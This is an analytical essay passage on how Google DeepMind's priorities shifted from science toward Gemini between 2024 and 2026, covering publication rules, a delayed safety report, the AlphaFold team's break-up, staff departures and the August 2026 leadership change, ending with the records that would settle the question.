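Google added to those duties in 2024. In April, Pichai announced in *Building for our AI future* that Google was moving every team that built large models into Google DeepMind, to put the work needing the most computing in one place. Some of Google's responsible-AI teams moved with them. In October, the team behind the Gemini chatbot app joined too. According to Google's *The AI opportunity*, executives expected this to improve feedback between users and researchers. Hassabis thus took charge of a consumer chatbot the same month he won a Nobel Prize for a narrow science system. By August 2026, the app had more than 950 million monthly users.

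Hassabis does not seem to have managed Gemini closely for long. Two people told the Reuters reporter Cai that he passed the job to his deputies soon after getting the model started in 2023 (*Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*). One of those deputies was Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer. In June 2025 Pichai also made Kavukcuoglu Google's chief AI architect, reporting directly to Pichai (Albergotti 2025, *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*). His task was to put Gemini into more of Google's products. He moved from London to California, and some leaders in London lost influence over Gemini.

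### Tighter rules on publishing

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) notes that the newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter reviews and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.

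DeepMind blocked some papers completely. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, the restrictions covered sensitive details of Gemini and comparisons that made it look worse than its rivals. DeepMind also stopped some papers about security flaws in other companies' models because it did not want to appear hostile. One scientist called being unable to publish a "career killer".

Márquez reports in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that another person could not imagine DeepMind publishing the transformer paper today. Google researchers published that paper in 2017, and OpenAI used its design to build ChatGPT. Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* that DeepMind replied that it was still committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community.

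Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian science-software company Iris.ai, said it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something like AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. The evidence does not support a claim that strong, because the embargo applied to generative AI and DeepMind announced AlphaGenome only two months later. It even published a white paper on AlphaEvolve that May, although the system had made Gemini cheaper to train.

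The rules could have mixed effects on safety. Publishing the transformer helped OpenAI compete with Google, so people who want slower progress towards AGI might prefer DeepMind to keep such ideas to itself. Holding back research on the weaknesses of AI models is harder to defend, because the models' users need to know about those weaknesses.

ITdaily also reports that teams working on commercial Gemini products had better access to resources than research teams. This matters more than the embargo for judging DeepMind's priorities. But ITdaily gives no figures, and a large model would need more computing power than most research projects whatever DeepMind's priorities were.

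### The safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google was also slow to publish safety information about one of its most important models. The main events, as reported by Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, and by Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, were:

- July 2023: at the White House, Google promises to publish a safety report for each major public model more powerful than the existing state of the art.
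- May 2024: at a summit in Seoul, Google promises to be open about its risk assessments and to explain what part outsiders, such as governments, play in them.
- Late March 2025: Google releases a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report and says the model leads common benchmarks "by meaningful margins".
- April 2025: about three weeks after the release, Google publishes a six-page model card, which one expert on AI governance calls "meager" and "worrisome".
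- Late June 2025: Google provides a longer report.
- August 2025: 60 British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of "a troubling breach of trust" in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI.

Part of the disagreement was about when a model counts as released. Google called the March version a preview, and said in May that a detailed report would come with the final version. The lawmakers wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it. Their definition makes more sense for safety, because a preview can do as much harm as a final version with the same abilities and safeguards.

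Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments. It said that its models, including Gemini 2.5, went through "rigorous safety checks", among them tests by the UK AI Security Institute. In April it had not answered when Nolan and Kahn asked whether the institute had tested the model. Google's reply addressed whether it had tested Gemini properly, but the lawmakers had also complained that the public had to wait months for the details.

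Other companies did similar things. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research system weeks after launch, and critics said Meta's report on Llama 4 was too short. The delay is therefore better evidence of industry-wide pressure than of anything specific to DeepMind. It is also evidence of how cautious DeepMind was, not of how much it valued science.

### The end of the AlphaFold team

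In July 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had broken up its dedicated AlphaFold team. The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic* reported that most of the original authors had moved to other work within the company, and that nearly a quarter of those who had been full-time DeepMind employees had left. DeepMind confirmed the reassignments. Some researchers went to projects built around Gemini, while others went to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or Isomorphic Labs.

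John Jumper and his AlphaFold colleague Jonas Adler had moved earlier in the year to "Code Strike", a team Google set up to improve its AI's programming and catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. In June Jumper announced he was leaving for Anthropic. Adler and a third AlphaFold researcher, Alexander Pritzel, followed him. A DeepMind employee told the newspaper that all three had been "instrumental, important, core members" and that their departures had surprised people inside the company.

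Pushmeet Kohli, who founded and leads DeepMind's science team, said the company had spent nine years on "grand challenges", each with a concrete goal. Each was a famous problem with a measurable solution, and DeepMind gave it a dedicated team. "The strategy has evolved," Kohli said. DeepMind is now also building Gemini-based systems, such as the AI co-scientist, to assist scientists in many fields and eventually to automate parts of their work.

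Press accounts disagree about when DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. The Next Web's *DeepMind won a Nobel for AlphaFold. Then it broke up the team* put the break-up less than a year after the Nobel. The *Financial Times* reported it about 21 months after the prize announcement, by which time many researchers had already moved. The Decoder says that most of the reassignments happened over the previous year, whereas a DeepMind spokesperson told Scientific American that many were more than a year old. If the spokesperson is right, some researchers moved within ten months of the prize, or even before it.

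The number who left is also uncertain. The AlphaFold 2 paper lists 29 authors. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff using public information, found that 13 of them (45%) had left DeepMind, according to Nolan's August article. The *Financial Times* counted only full-time DeepMind staff and covered more than one paper. Zeki may also have counted people who moved to Isomorphic as having left, in which case Alphabet lost fewer people than Zeki's figure suggests.

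Biologists outside the company found the decision reasonable. Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School, whose research helped lead to AlphaFold, said she would have done the same. "Why would you carry on if you were already done?" she asked. John Moult, the co-founder of CASP, was not surprised. He doubted that the break-up would do much harm, because other groups were already extending the work. AlphaFold's database and prediction server are still available.

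Marks and Moult have a good case if the goal was to predict the structures of single proteins. DeepMind could still have given the team a harder goal, such as predicting how proteins change shape as they work. After the team ended, some of its researchers went on to other scientific problems at DeepMind.

The coding assignment is harder to reconcile with a laboratory that puts science first. Google used Jumper, a chemist with a Nobel Prize, to improve a product that was behind its competitors. DeepMind could reply that better programming also helps science, as AlphaEvolve shows, and Jumper may have asked for the move. But the stated purpose of Code Strike was to catch up with rivals.

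### Why researchers left

Jumper was one of several famous researchers to leave in 2026. Noam Shazeer, who co-led the Gemini project, announced his move to OpenAI in the same week. Less than two years earlier, Google had paid more than $2 billion in a deal that brought back Shazeer and part of his team from the startup Character.AI, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*. David Silver, who led AlphaGo, had already left to found Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round.

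Zeki's figures suggest a broader change. In spring 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left. By the third quarter of 2026 it hired about two, which was still more than it lost. Of those who left in the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, so at least 60% joined companies that also build general-purpose models.

Zeki also compared the specialities of the people who arrived and left during those 12 months. Of those who left, 19.2% specialised in language models and related systems, compared with 15.6% of those who arrived. Nolan calls this a net loss, but a lower share among arrivals does not necessarily mean that DeepMind had fewer of these specialists. If 200 people arrived for every 100 who left, about 31 of the arrivals and 19 of the leavers would be specialists, and DeepMind would have gained 12. Machine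 learning for science, by contrast, was one of the areas in which DeepMind was gaining ground. This is some of the best evidence that the company has not given up on science, although Zeki's count depends on public information and does not show what new employees work on.

Current and former employees told Nolan that people left for reasons including large offers from rivals, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages*, which draws on reporting by CNBC and Semafor, also cites limited access to chips. Google Cloud was selling the same chips to Anthropic, a DeepMind rival.

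A former DeepMind engineer gave Nolan a reason that bears more directly on the charge about recruitment. The engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining an AI research laboratory, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". This is close to the evidence needed to support that charge, but it is one anonymous account, and "an AI research laboratory" could mean a place to work on AGI as easily as one to work on proteins.

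Military work drove others away. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, asked Pichai to reconsider, and Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at DeepMind, resigned over the deal in June. London staff had begun a union campaign in May (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily but offered talks through Britain's conciliation service.

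### The change of leadership in August 2026

Google's position in the race had meanwhile worsened. Gemini 3 briefly led the field in November 2025, but Anthropic and OpenAI soon overtook it. Google unveiled Gemini 3.5 Pro in May 2026 and promised it for June, but missed that date and another in mid-July, and still had not released the model at the start of August. Three engineers told Nolan that the model was delayed because Google had not made coding a priority. One engineer said Google had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at conversation. By that account, other products, rather than science, had drawn Google's attention away from coding.

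Google co-founder Sergey Brin was pressing DeepMind to hurry. Two people familiar with his remarks told Cai that he had urged important staff to go "all in" on Gemini. One of Cai's sources said he also pushed for more resources for recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human help.

On 5 August Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He continued to run Isomorphic Labs. Kavukcuoglu took over DeepMind as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, with responsibility for Gemini, frontier research and the Gemini app. Dean left the same day to start a company with three colleagues. Google told Axios that Dean's departure and Hassabis's new role were unconnected (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026).

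In the memos he and Pichai published, Hassabis wrote that AGI was close and that he wanted time to influence what came next. He also planned to do more at Isomorphic, because he considers human health the most important use of AI. Semafor reports that he found management unfulfilling and had stepped back from daily operations about a year earlier, which supports the idea that he chose the change. Kavukcuoglu, by contrast, wrote in his own memo that his "primary focus" would be delivering the Gemini roadmap on the way to AGI, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*.

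The change probably gives Hassabis more time for science but less power over Google's most capable models. Kavukcuoglu has the final say on major decisions at DeepMind, and Hassabis advises him. This weakens the argument that the race is safer with Hassabis in it, because he no longer decides when DeepMind releases a model, though he can still press governments for outside tests.

Many employees worried about the laboratory's independence. Engineers who spoke to Nolan (2026) for *Google’s DeepMind is having an identity crisis* said that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and that DeepMind was losing its separate identity. They also feared for the "firewall" between DeepMind and its parent. A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and research autonomy.

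Both sides have some evidence. Hassabis and much of the leadership are still based in London. But Kavukcuoglu works in California, and staff learned at a meeting on 6 August that several non-technical teams would move from DeepMind to Google. According to three of Cai's sources, some of the leaders who left had let their staff do research unrelated to training Gemini. Google did not immediately tell those teams what would happen to their projects. What happens to the projects would be a better test of research autonomy than either side's description of it.

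### Discovery Loop, the DeepMind Institute and Gemini 4

Dean's new company, Discovery Loop, is a public benefit corporation, so it has a stated public purpose as well as a duty to its investors. His co-founders are Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Dean told the *New York Times* that, outside a public company, they could make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interests. In December, Dean announced in *Our Seed Round* (2026) that the company had raised $1.2 billion and had a founding team of 43 people. Alphabet was one of the investors.

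Discovery Loop wants to automate the research cycle of proposing an experiment, running it, studying the result and trying again. It hopes eventually to work on medicines, solar energy and clean water, but it will first research machine learning and use the results to improve its own technology.

This resembles DeepMind's own two-step founding plan. It also shows that the word "science" is a poor guide to a company's effect on the AGI race. Discovery Loop may help to cure diseases, but its first project is to automate AI research, which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty is meant to prevent. Its website lists both AlphaFold and Gemini among its founding team's achievements, so a company that begins with AI research is now using AlphaFold's prestige to appeal to possible recruits.

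In September, DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute to publish essays and research on AGI. Its directors are Hassabis, Shane Legg and James Manyika, who oversees Google's research division. They wrote that AI systems still failed at some basic tasks but that they expected those gaps to close soon. One of their concerns was "the potential for loss of control in future self-improving systems" (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). If Cai's source is right about Brin, Google was putting more resources into the kind of system that worried the institute's directors.

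Legg told the *Financial Times* that Amodei's call to slow the release of frontier models was "worth considering". The institute gives him and Hassabis a place to make such arguments, and researchers from outside Google can also publish there. Its articles do not represent Google's official view, though, and its announced role gives it no authority over Gemini.

In his August memo, Hassabis mentioned that Gemini 4 was in progress. By December the public could use Gemini 4 models, and DeepMind had used an internal version for its work on the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. So the same family of models serves both Google's customers and DeepMind's science, and a researcher who moves to Gemini may still contribute to science.

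### Three readings of the same events

This history has at least three possible interpretations. Science may still be DeepMind's purpose, with Gemini now the best tool for it. The science may have been cover for an AGI programme and mattered less once Google needed products. Or DeepMind may have cared about science, but competition pushed the science aside. The table shows how well each interpretation fits the main facts.

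| Fact | Science remains the purpose | Science was cover | Competition displaced science | Fits all three? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google merged its laboratories and gave Hassabis its general AI and chatbot | Fits: he wants general AI for science | Fits: general AI was always the aim | Fits: Google was responding to ChatGPT | **Yes** |
| DeepMind restricted papers on generative AI | Fits, if scientific papers still appear freely | Fits: openness ended when it became costly | Fits: the rules keep ideas from rivals | **Yes** |
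| Google published Gemini 2.5 Pro's safety report late | Fits: the delay concerned caution, not science | Fits, for the same reason | Fits: Google was in a hurry | **Yes** |
| DeepMind reassigned most AlphaFold authors | Fits: they had solved their problem | Fits: DeepMind already had its prize | Fits: Gemini needed people | **Yes** |
| Jumper and Adler moved to a coding team | Fits poorly, unless the aim was to automate science | Fits | Fits well | No |
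| Kohli's team turned from grand challenges to Gemini-based tools | Fits: the tools could help every field | Fits: the science now promotes Gemini | Fits: Gemini shapes even the science | **Yes** |
| DeepMind gained ground in machine learning for science | Fits well | Fits only if DeepMind still wants the cover | Fits poorly | No |
| Hassabis became chair and Kavukcuoglu put Gemini first | Fits: Hassabis has more time for science | Fits: Google kept the famous scientist but moved power elsewhere | Fits: Google wanted to catch up | **Yes** |
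| Dean left for more freedom from financial interests | Fits poorly | Says little | Fits | No |
| DeepMind opened an institute to discuss AGI | Fits: its directors want AGI to benefit society | Fits: essays cost little and look responsible | Fits: its directors can discuss a slowdown while Google hurries | **Yes** |
| DeepMind uses Gemini 4 for both products and mathematics | Fits | Fits | Fits: science gets what the products allow | **Yes** |

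Eight of the eleven facts fit all three interpretations, so they cannot show which is right. Of the other three, the coding assignment and Dean's departure support the view that competition displaced science, while the hiring figures support the view that science remains a purpose. Dean's departure is the weakest evidence of the three, because he was leaving Google after 27 years and had not come from DeepMind's science programme.

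None of these facts is strong evidence that the science was cover for the AGI race, because that claim is mostly about why DeepMind chose its projects before 2023. The break-up of the AlphaFold team counts slightly against the claim, because a company that valued the team mainly for its reputation could have kept a small group at little cost and continued to advertise it.

The interpretations may also be compatible. Hassabis may want AGI for science as much as ever, while Google wants Gemini to earn money and beat its rivals. On the present evidence, competition clearly displaced some of DeepMind's scientists and helped change how it organises scientific work. The evidence that DeepMind does less science in total is much weaker.

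### The records that would settle it

The most useful evidence would be a yearly record of how much computing power DeepMind has given each project since about 2016. Google must have much of this information, since a source told CNBC that the company allocates computing power years in advance among research teams, products and cloud customers.

Anyone reading those records would need both the amounts and the shares. Suppose, with invented numbers, that DeepMind had 100 units of computing in 2021 and used 30 for science. If it had 1,000 units in 2026 and used 60 for science, its scientists would have twice as much, but their share would have fallen from 30% to 6%. Hassabis could then say that science was growing and a critic could say that Gemini had crowded it out, and both would be right.

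Gemini makes it harder to measure how much of DeepMind's computing goes to science, because DeepMind trains the model once and then uses it for many purposes. Counting all the training compute toward products would understate science's share, while counting it all toward science would plainly overstate it. One compromise would be to divide it in proportion to use. If scientific projects accounted for 2% of the computing used to run Gemini, 2% of the training compute would count toward science.

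Rejected requests for chips would be more revealing than chip totals. If science teams usually got the chips they asked for before ChatGPT and often lost them to Gemini afterwards, competition probably displaced their work. If they were already losing chips to general AI projects in 2018, when nobody was racing to release chatbots, science was probably never the priority that DeepMind suggested. If they still got most of what they asked for in 2026, the claim that science remains the purpose would be much stronger.

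Staff records might show who asked to leave AlphaFold, who moved because a manager told them to, and how much of their new work was scientific. A log of papers that DeepMind delayed or blocked, sorted by subject, would show whether the publication rules had spread from generative AI to biology and mathematics.

To find out whether anyone had planned the science as cover, historians would need the emails and minutes from around 2016 in which DeepMind's leaders discussed why they should work on proteins. Computing records could not settle the question, since a company can spend a great deal on a project for its reputation.
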